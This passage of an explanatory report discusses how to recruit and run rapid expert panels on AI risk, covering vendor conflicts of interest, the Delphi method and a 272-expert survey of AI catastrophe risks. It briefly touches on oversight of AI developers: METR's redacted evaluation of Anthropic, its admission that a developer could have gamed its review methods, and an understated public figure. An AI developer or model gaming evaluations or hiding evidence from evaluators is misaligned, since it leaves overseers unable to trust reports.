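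How influence should be shared within a panel also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Lorenz's students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. Their median first answer was 130, but a few huge guesses pulled the average up to 2,644. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. It found that concentrated influence tends to help when a few extreme guesses distort the average, because the most influential person rarely made one of them. When the estimates are more evenly spread, it is better for everyone to have similar influence. Extreme guesses can easily distort estimates of financial damage, but they are less of a problem for probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

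All of these experiments used quick questions with known answers, and most participants were strangers with no reputation to protect. Members of a real panel know who is senior and who might fund their next project, so a few people probably have even more influence than the talkative participants had in the online chats. A panel of 30 could follow the Buenos Aires method in about an hour. Each member writes down an estimate, six groups of five discuss the question separately, and each member then revises their estimate alone before the organiser averages all 30. Panels that can't meet usually use anonymous rounds instead.

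### Four ways to recruit

Organisers can recruit a panel through an open call, nominations, a random sample from a list, or seats reserved for particular disciplines. Few experiments compare these methods, so the table relies mostly on reasoning about how each one works.

| Route | Who tends to be missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | People who aren't worried, are too busy or never see the call | Hours |
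| Nomination | People outside the nominators' circle, including their critics | A day or two |
| Random sample from a defined population | People who decline, and anyone the list leaves out | Days with a ready list, weeks without one |
| Seats by discipline | Fields the organiser didn't think of | A few days |

An open call is the fastest way to recruit a panel, but it is also the most exposed to self-selection. Nomination avoids some of this, since the organiser approaches people who might not have volunteered, but it tends to produce a panel of friends and colleagues. An easy improvement is to ask each nominator to name someone who disagrees with them.

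Caviola and Saad recruited their 67 experts on digital minds through research groups, academic networks and professional contacts, and by approaching authors in the field. They warn that their panel probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important, and suggest also consulting a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers. Both surveys produced an estimate of a 50% chance of computer systems with subjective experience by 2050, though the questions were not identical. The agreement is reassuring on that question, but the bias could still affect other answers, such as how much political attention the subject deserves.

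Only a random sample gives everyone in a chosen population a known chance of being invited. The organiser has to define that population, for example everyone who has published on hospital security in the last five years, and then get enough of the sample to take part. A low response rate brings self-selection back. The organiser can roughly estimate the effect of self-selection by comparing people who answered on the first day with those who needed two reminders. If the late responders are much less worried, people who never answered are probably even less worried.

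Allocating panel seats by discipline can lower ρ. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a professional community and 0.1 between communities. Ten experts from one community then count as 1.8 independent opinions, and 250 count as 2.0. Two experts from each of five communities count as about 4.3. For the hospital question, the five might be malware analysts, hospital IT managers, insurers who pay ransomware claims, police who investigate the gangs, and superforecasters, whose record against domain experts is mixed. Seats for vendors raise separate problems, because vendors have relevant knowledge but also a financial interest.

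The routes also work well together. An organiser can draw up a list for each discipline in a quiet month, choose people from each list at random and ask them in advance whether they would serve at short notice. The slow part of recruitment is then done before the next announcement.

### What large open groups are good for

Effective panel size measures how well a group can estimate something, but a group also has to find mistakes. Averaging needs many independent opinions, while one person can notice that a recommendation would shut down a hospital's ventilators. Suppose one specialist in 50 knows enough about medical devices to see the problem. A random panel of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one such specialist, and a random group of 250 has a 99% chance.

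A large group can cover specialities that the organiser didn't know to invite. Missing these is the main weakness of reserving seats. The readers in a large group can be useful even if their forecasts aren't independent. But they need evidence to check, and 250 readers who have seen only a company's summary will not find an error in its unpublished tests. Somebody also has to read all their comments over a weekend and decide which ones to accept. Each reader may also assume that another has checked the difficult part.

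Open groups can also make advice more legitimate. A security chief is more likely to trust and act on a statement that people in similar jobs had a chance to change. Navajas and colleagues give sharing responsibility, including more people and avoiding elitism as reasons to give everyone an equal voice, even where a selected few might be more accurate. These are good reasons to invite many people, but they don't affect whether the estimate is right.

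An organiser can get most of both benefits by giving the two groups different jobs. A panel of 15 to 30 people from different communities makes the estimates, and a much larger open group then looks for errors and omissions in the draft. Members of the larger group should write down their own estimates before seeing the panel's, in case one of them knows something the panel doesn't. The published statement should give each group's size and job, because a minister who reads "reviewed by 250 experts" could otherwise think that 250 people had separately arrived at the same figure.

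## Vendors on the panel: what they know and how their interests bias advice

The people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it. The day after an announcement, outside specialists can describe how criminals have used earlier tools, but only the company knows how often its model broke into a test network and how much help it needed. In the encryption case, outside cryptographers could not check the two laboratories' account because the laboratories withheld their methods.

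The company also has a large stake in how a panel describes its model, as does the other kind of vendor, a firm that sells protection against the danger. Suppose an employee of a security firm estimates that ransomware will disrupt 40 of the minister's 400 hospitals, when most members say 15. The employee may have seen criminals preparing attacks that nobody else on the panel knows about. But the firm can also sell more to frightened hospitals. The estimate alone doesn't show whether it is higher because of the employee's knowledge or the firm's interests, and the employee may not know either.

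### Which way the interests pull

Security firms generally gain from alarm. An AI developer's interests are harder to determine, because it attracts customers and investors if its models seem very capable but regulators if they seem dangerous. A developer may even gain from talk of danger if it expects strict rules to hurt its competitors more. Panels still can't safely ignore developers, since company leaders' loose public forecasts of AI progress have so far been more accurate than superforecasters' formal ones.

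Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how hard it is to guess the direction of a vendor's bias. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

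METR later concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If a panel had marked down the August figure because it assumed AI companies always exaggerate, its estimate would have been further from METR's.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied for decades how ties to drug companies relate to experts' advice. In *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 of these studies for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They compared how often documents recommended a drug or device when the writers or committee members had financial conflicts and when they did not. A risk ratio above 1 means that documents by people with conflicts were favourable more often.

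| Type of document | Documents | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A ratio of 1.26 would mean that if 50 out of 100 documents by writers without conflicts of interest recommended a drug, 63 out of 100 by writers with conflicts did. For each type of document, the confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference. Only the combined analysis has an interval that excludes 1, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance. However, all four estimates are above 1.

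The best evidence on panels comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, along with members' reported financial interests. Members with a financial tie only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members with no ties. For a member otherwise 50% likely to side with the sponsor, that means about 60%. AJMC, a medical news site, reports that the researcher later also put the increase at roughly 10 percentage points.

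FDA committee members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members with no financial ties, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, *p* = 0.48). *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, published in The Milbank Quarterly, also links favourable votes to owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it, again only when the member had no ties to competitors.

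Earlier, smaller studies had found little evidence that conflicts of interest affected votes. According to the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet, the consumer group Public Citizen looked at 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak link between some types of conflict and voting. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Peter Lurie, who led the study, still wanted tighter rules, and told the Los Angeles Times in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that nobody would accept such a standard for a jury.

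Both findings can be true, because few members of these committees had conflicts. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of those present had reported one. Even if all their ties were to the sponsor alone, and each was 10 percentage points more likely to vote in its favour, the expected share of favourable votes would rise by only 1.3 points. On an AI panel where vendors' employees fill half the seats, the same shift would raise it by 5 points, or by about 17 points if they leaned as strongly as the sponsors' own advisory board members. Nobody knows whether AI vendors' employees lean that much, but an employee depends on the company more than a paid adviser does.

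### What the correlations can and cannot show

Fifteen of the 21 studies in the Cochrane review compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. A company with an unusually good drug may attract both paid consultants and favourable reviews. Companies also choose their advisers, and probably prefer experts who already think well of their products.

Pham-Kanter's finding about competitors is some evidence that the interest itself matters. If ties only reflected general enthusiasm for new drugs, members with ties to several companies should also have voted for approval more often. However, the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be chance, since two results don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant.

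A panel full of a company's advisers will lean towards the company, whether payment changed the advisers' minds or the company hired experts who already agreed with it. The cause does matter for the remedy, because experts who already agreed with the company will still agree with it after they resign from its board.

These studies measured how favourable the advice was, not whether the drug turned out to work, so they don't show that the conflicted experts were wrong. Some members without ties may have been too sceptical. Experts with industry ties tend to publish more and win more research grants. After a US law in effect kept conflicted members off the FDA's committees, the members' average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval became more common. So excluding everyone with a tie may make a panel less knowledgeable without making it more cautious.

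Interests can also be professional. Cochrane's reviewers found one study of such interests, covering 12 breast cancer guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (risk ratio 2.10), though the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77. On an AI panel, the equivalent might be a biosecurity researcher whose next grant depends on governments worrying about AI and biology, which questions about only shares and salaries would miss.

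### Company influence on AI rules and lists

The European Union's Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is a large example of experts drafting with vendor input. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to write it in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups led by experts, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia. The structure looked sensible because companies could comment but independent experts chose the words.

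Critics said that the companies found other ways to influence the drafting. ANSA (2025) reported that in March 2025 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the early drafts reinterpreted and narrowed a law that elected legislators had already agreed. The next month, according to Euronews (2025), an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobby papers, found that technology companies had "structural advantages" and more access to the drafting. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, smaller participants could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati write that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

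The campaigners also objected that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had failed to respond to this concern. In June they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, Euronews reported.

These complaints are stronger evidence of unequal access than of its effect on the text. The campaign groups exist to oppose corporate lobbying, so they have an interest here too. Some extra meetings with developers were reasonable, since the code would apply to them and they knew how their models worked. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach". Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, so it didn't get everything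 it wanted. Outsiders could judge the companies' influence much better if the drafters had published each requested change alongside their decision on it. A small rapid panel can do that in a shared spreadsheet.

Vendors can also influence security lists for AI products, though more subtly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its first top ten for applications built on language models in 2023. Nearly 500 people joined the project and more than 125 contributed actively, among them employees of AI and security companies. They proposed 43 threats and voted in several rounds to narrow them to ten. OWASP doesn't endorse products, but customers ask about the threats in its top ten, and security firms can sell protection against them. If many voters work for firms that already sell protection against one of the 43 threats, that threat has an advantage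 even if everybody votes sincerely, because those voters know it well and see it every day. A list like this is useful for finding out which dangers exist, but less reliable for judging which matter most.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Other panels could easily copy the limit on affiliations, which also helps keep members' errors independent. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, which gives members' interests fewer chances to bias its advice. Conflicts matter most when a panel recommends that people buy or ban something.

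### Comparing the safeguards

Several safeguards let an organiser use vendors' knowledge without giving them control over the advice. The table lists the problems each one leaves unsolved. It is based mostly on reasoning, since hardly anyone has tested whether these safeguards make advice more accurate.

| Safeguard | What it leaves in place | Time a rapid panel needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All of the influence, unless somebody acts on it | An hour or two |
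| Recusal from votes | Influence over the discussion and the draft | Minutes, once interests are known |
| Evidence without a vote | The vendor's choice of what to show | Half a day |
| Conflict-free chair and majority | A united minority that knows more than the others | A day or two of recruiting |
| No product names | Advice that only one company's product satisfies | Minutes |
| Outside evaluator with internal access | The company's control over access and publication | Weeks, unless the evaluator is already there |

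Panels usually handle conflicts of interest through disclosure, but experts often disclose badly. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts. Only one guideline included a conflict statement, and it covered three of its four authors. The researchers could check the other authors using other records, but AI has few such records, so a panel organiser will mostly depend on what members say.

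Disclosure forms often miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees. At 38% of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of the meetings, the group had money from the sponsor itself. Representatives often did not disclose these links at the meetings. The FDA's form covers such ties under a catch-all heading, "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the page and doesn't mention organisations. An AI panel should ask directly who funds a member's employer and any group the member helps to run, because many AI safety non-profits depend on donors who have invested in AI companies.

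Disclosure also rarely leads people to step aside. In the Public Citizen study, 28% of committee members disclosed a conflict and only 1% recused themselves. An organiser should therefore set a rule for who may vote and publish it before asking about interests, so that no member has to decide whether their own conflict disqualifies them.

A panel that lets vendors give evidence but not vote keeps most of their knowledge. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports a survey of more than 400 past and present FDA committee members. About two thirds wanted experts with conflicts of interest to take part without voting, 23% would let them vote, and 10% would exclude them. The survey measures what members find acceptable, so it can't show whether a vendor who argues at length but doesn't vote has less influence than one who votes without speaking.

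The panel can limit that influence by having the vendor submit its evidence in writing, including the failed tests, answer questions in front of all the members, and leave before they write their estimates. The organiser should ask for raw results instead of a summary, and for a list of what the vendor has held back. The list is worth requesting even if the vendor has held back nearly everything, because the panel can then publish that fact.

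**A rule requiring a conflict-free majority** only works if someone enforces it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 medical organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to industry. These organisations had months to find members, and a panel with two days will be under much more pressure to make an exception. If an organiser can't find enough unconflicted specialists, it is better to publish the actual proportion than to claim a standard the panel missed. It matters most that the chair is free of conflicts, because the chair decides who speaks, which comments go into the draft and when discussion ends.

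Leaving out product names prevents only crude advertising. "Every hospital should run an AI tool that scans its software for flaws" names no company, but if three companies sell such tools, the recommendation is worth a great deal to them. An editor can check each recommendation by asking which members' employers would earn money if everyone followed it. If several would, the panel should also give an option that involves buying nothing, such as turning a feature off. The same check is worth applying to the April 2026 briefing on software flaws.

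### An outside evaluator with inside access

A panel doesn't have to take a vendor's word if someone more independent has seen the vendor's evidence. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 doing something like this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for such work, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

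METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up a lot or hardly at all.

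METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In return, METR could state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

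So readers have to trust METR on the part that matters most, and its earlier work gives them some reason to. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate, and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the access changed their minds. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's risk report doesn't fully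 prove its independence, though, because the finding also supported Amodei's public warnings.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group". SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was not independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers equivalent to money. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. With about 35 employees, METR can examine only a little of what a company with thousands of staff does, and only while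 the company grants it access.

The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because a team of two and a half was enough to find that the public August figure understated the private one. The other objections still stand. METR acknowledged in 2025 that a developer could have gamed the review methods it used at the time. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would cost little given how much readers now rely on its word.

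Eleven weeks is far too long for a rapid panel. But an evaluator who already works inside a company when it makes an announcement could answer a panel's questions within days, including ones whose full answers have to stay secret. Panels without such an evaluator can still copy METR's terms by letting a vendor withhold details, as long as the panel discloses this in its statement and marks every conclusion that depends on the withheld details.

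### Do anonymity and averaging cancel out interests?

Panels often argue that conflicts of interest hardly matter if members answer anonymously and the organisers report only the combined result. Saeri and colleagues make this argument in the statement of competing interests for their 272-expert study. They acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but say that anonymity and aggregate reporting limited how much individual interests could influence the results.

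One biased member has little effect on the average of a large panel. If one of a panel's 272 members overstates a risk by 50 percentage points, the average rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Anonymity also helps employees who disagree with their employer. A developer's safety researcher may privately put a risk at 30% but be unwilling to say so in front of a colleague from the press office.

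But people in the same industry often lean in the same direction. If a quarter of the 272 overstated the risk by 20 points, the average would rise by 5 points, and adding members in the same mix would not reduce that. Anonymity wouldn't either, because someone who has come to believe in a danger by selling protection against it will give the same answer in private. Opposite biases cancel out only if the panel has the right mix of worried security firms and reassuring developers, and nobody can know that mix in advance.

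Interests can also bias advice through the choice of questions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the collection, analysis or interpretation of the data. Nothing suggests that the bank biased the questions, but anonymous answers would not have revealed it if it had. That is a good reason to publish who saw the questionnaire and what they changed.

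An organiser can hide members' names from each other and from readers but still check for a shared bias by recording which answers came from people with a stake. Suppose 12 of the minister's 30 panellists work for security vendors and expect ransomware to disrupt 40 hospitals on average, while the other 18 expect 15. The average for the whole panel is 25, which matches neither group's view. Using the median would reduce the vendors' influence but not remove it. If all 12 vendors gave higher answers than everyone else, the median would fall between the 15th and 16th lowest of the other 18 members' estimates, near the top of their range.

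The gap between the vendors' 40 and the other panellists' 15 might come from the vendors' interests or from what they know. To find out, the organiser can ask the vendors for the evidence behind their estimates, remove the numbers to avoid anchoring, and show the evidence to the other 18. If the 18 then raise their average to 35, the vendors probably knew something the others didn't. If it stays at 15, either the evidence was weak or the vendors could not share the strongest part of it, and the minister should see both figures and the reason for the difference. Groups this small often differ by chance, so the exercise is worth doing only when the gap is large and the question matters to the decision.

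## Collecting judgements in rounds: the Delphi method

Once the minister's 30 panellists have each written down how many hospitals they expect ransomware to disrupt, the Delphi method lets them exchange estimates and reasons in writing, without names, and then answer again. A police officer who knows that a large gang has just broken up can tell the rest, which wouldn't be possible if the panellists shared nothing. The exchange is written and anonymous because the most talkative member might determine the answer if they all met in one room.

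The method comes from RAND, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer tried it on a question about nuclear war. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The method did produce agreement, as the highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. But the estimates were never tested, so nobody knows whether the experts also moved closer to the truth.

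### How the rounds work

In the first round, each member answers alone. Suppose the median answer to the hospital question is 15 and the middle half of the answers lies between 11 and 22. The organiser sends everyone these three figures and asks them to answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which members whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them.

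A security manager who estimated 40 might write that criminals are already testing hospital login pages, while someone who estimated 6 might write that most hospitals replaced their weakest software in the autumn. The organiser removes anything that would identify the writers, circulates the reasons and asks for new estimates. After the last round, the organiser reports the median and any remaining spread.

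Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that each part of the procedure deals with a known weakness of meetings. Anonymity keeps dominant people from swaying the rest. Written feedback through an organiser cuts out the large part of committee talk that serves members' own interests and has little to do with the question. Calculating the group's answer instead of negotiating it reduces the pressure to agree, because the answer of a member who disagrees to the end still counts. Repetition lets members use what they have learned, so someone who misread the question and included private clinics can correct the figure.

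### Does it make answers more accurate?

Much of the early evidence comes from students answering quiz questions. In 1968 RAND researchers asked groups of 11 to 30 university students for figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, then showed them the median and the range of the middle half of the answers and asked again. Dalkey reports that the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. So when feedback changed the median, the median improved 64% of the time. But the average gain was small, and the answers converged much faster than their accuracy improved.

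Dalkey also compared the method with discussion. Two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaire gave the better answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate study by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better on 13 and the groups that talked freely did better on two.

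Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called this comparison unfair. Campbell's discussion groups had no chair and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, so a normal committee might have done better. Campbell also didn't compare either kind of group's forecasts with a simple extension of the recent trend, which individual forecasters often fail to beat.

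The best-known review of the evidence, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which the organiser combines the answers of people who never interact. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it does better than other structured procedures.

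If Delphi made no difference, it would win at least 12 of 14 untied studies less than 1% of the time. It would win at least five of six about 11% of the time, so its advantage over discussion is much less certain. The counts also give narrow and large wins the same weight, and researchers may not have published every disappointing result.

According to *BARD* (2020), the advantage holds at least for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. The hospital question calls for a short-term forecast of a quantity, so a Delphi round is probably worth the minister's time. The advantage may not extend to forecasts of AI catastrophes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) mentions only one study of the method's long-term accuracy. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original design in important ways, which makes laboratory results hard to apply to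 a real panel.

### Agreement or conformity?

Sackman's main objection was that the agreement may be just conformity, because members who have seen the median tend to treat it as the correct answer. He compared this with a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room judged how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed but seemed to drift because they had nothing to compare it with. Their estimates differed when they judged alone and soon converged when they heard one another's. Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds. Sackman suspected that the last holdouts give in partly to spare everyone another questionnaire. Woudenberg, who evaluated the method in 1991, also objected that convergence may be conformity.

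Sackman also thought that many panel members answer too quickly to form considered opinions worth exchanging. The organiser of one study suggested that an hour would be enough for its 207 questions. Sackman, who was on the panel, took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question, and told the organiser that the answers deserved no confidence. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using the method until experiments justified it. However, Sackman had not compared it systematically with the alternatives, and conceded that the case against most published results was not proven.

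Dalkey's experiments partly support the objection. How far members moved depended mostly on their distance from the median and much less on their distance from the truth. In the first round, the questions with the most disagreement also had the largest errors on average, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, so anyone who still used the spread to judge accuracy would have been overconfident.

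But conformity alone can't explain why medians improved, because if every member moved to the median, it would stay where it was. Dalkey found that members who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed. Suppose ransomware will disrupt 20 hospitals, half the panel stick to answers averaging 18, and the other half start at an average of 10. The panel's average is 14. If the second half all move to 14, the panel's average rises to 16, although nobody has learned anything new.

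The same movement makes the panel's average less accurate when the stubborn members are wrong. If the true number is 8, the average starts six too high and ends eight too high. Becker and colleagues' online groups also improved because accurate people revised less, but nobody knows whether this holds for panels judging a new AI model. On those panels, the members who hold firm may be the best informed, or they may have publicly predicted the danger for years.

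An organiser can guard against conformity with fairly little effort, most simply by publishing the first-round median and spread beside the final ones. The organiser can also ask members who change their answers which fact persuaded them. If most can't name one, the panel has probably drifted towards the median. Dalkey suggested telling members only what percentage of the panel gave a lower answer, so that they have no median to aim at. Ojanen and colleagues, who wanted a range of policy options, shared only general findings from their first round. Their panel could not have shown much individual change anyway, since only 12 of the 19 people who answered the second questionnaire had answered the first.

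Circulating reasons as well as numbers didn't make the answers more accurate when Dalkey tested it against a control group. But students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have few facts to share. A panelist with relevant knowledge, such as the police officer who knows about the gang, could change the panel's estimate for a good reason.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used the method to compare risks from AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could trace, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

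The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

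The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further precautions specific to AI. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and one another's anonymous comments. The form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which stayed the same unless the expert changed them.

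Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
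| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The order within the table means little, because the average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10% with precautions.

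The experts gave the main responsibility for dealing with most of the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The team counted these ratings, made on a five-point scale, as consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and a minimum share of experts chose the median itself. That share is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement, so the two versions can give different results. Publishing one exact rule before the first round avoids this.

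Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus 81% of the time and ratings of "moderately vulnerable" only 14% of the time. The second half of the rule may explain part of the gap. A median of 5, the top of the scale, means that about half the experts chose 5, while a median of 3 can occur when very few chose 3.

The team set no consensus threshold for severity, so the finding about the 18 risks is an average of sharply differing estimates, although a reader could easily mistake it for agreement among the experts. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

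MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, makes the misreading more likely. Its first heading states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and only the line below attributes the figure to experts. A minister who read just the heading might think somebody had measured the risk.

Saeri and colleagues list many limitations. Their experts were specialists without a record of accurate forecasts. People who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only their own subjects, which may be the ones that worry them most. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in Europe or North America. Each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" precautions would involve, and the study did not ask which precautions would work.

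Small changes in the definitions could also move a risk across the 10% line. During a pilot test, the team raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms exceed $10 billion a year. The team reports that the estimates were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten, so estimates of 20% and 2% would count as consistent.

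The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and two of its employees were among the paper's more than 180 authors, many of whom were panellists. The five researchers who ran the study declared no competing interests.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Someone who reads that 18 catastrophes each have at least a 10% chance may wonder how likely it is that the world avoids them all. If each has exactly a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

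1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 1 − 0.15 = 85%.

The opposite extreme is that one chain of events would cause all the catastrophes. The chance of at least one would then equal the chance of the likeliest, which is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. It can't be lower, because that catastrophe alone would be enough. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with any chance from about one in five to near certainty.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, a biological weapon made with AI's help that killed a million people could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panel would therefore probably have put the joint probability well below 85%, but nobody knows the figure it would have given.

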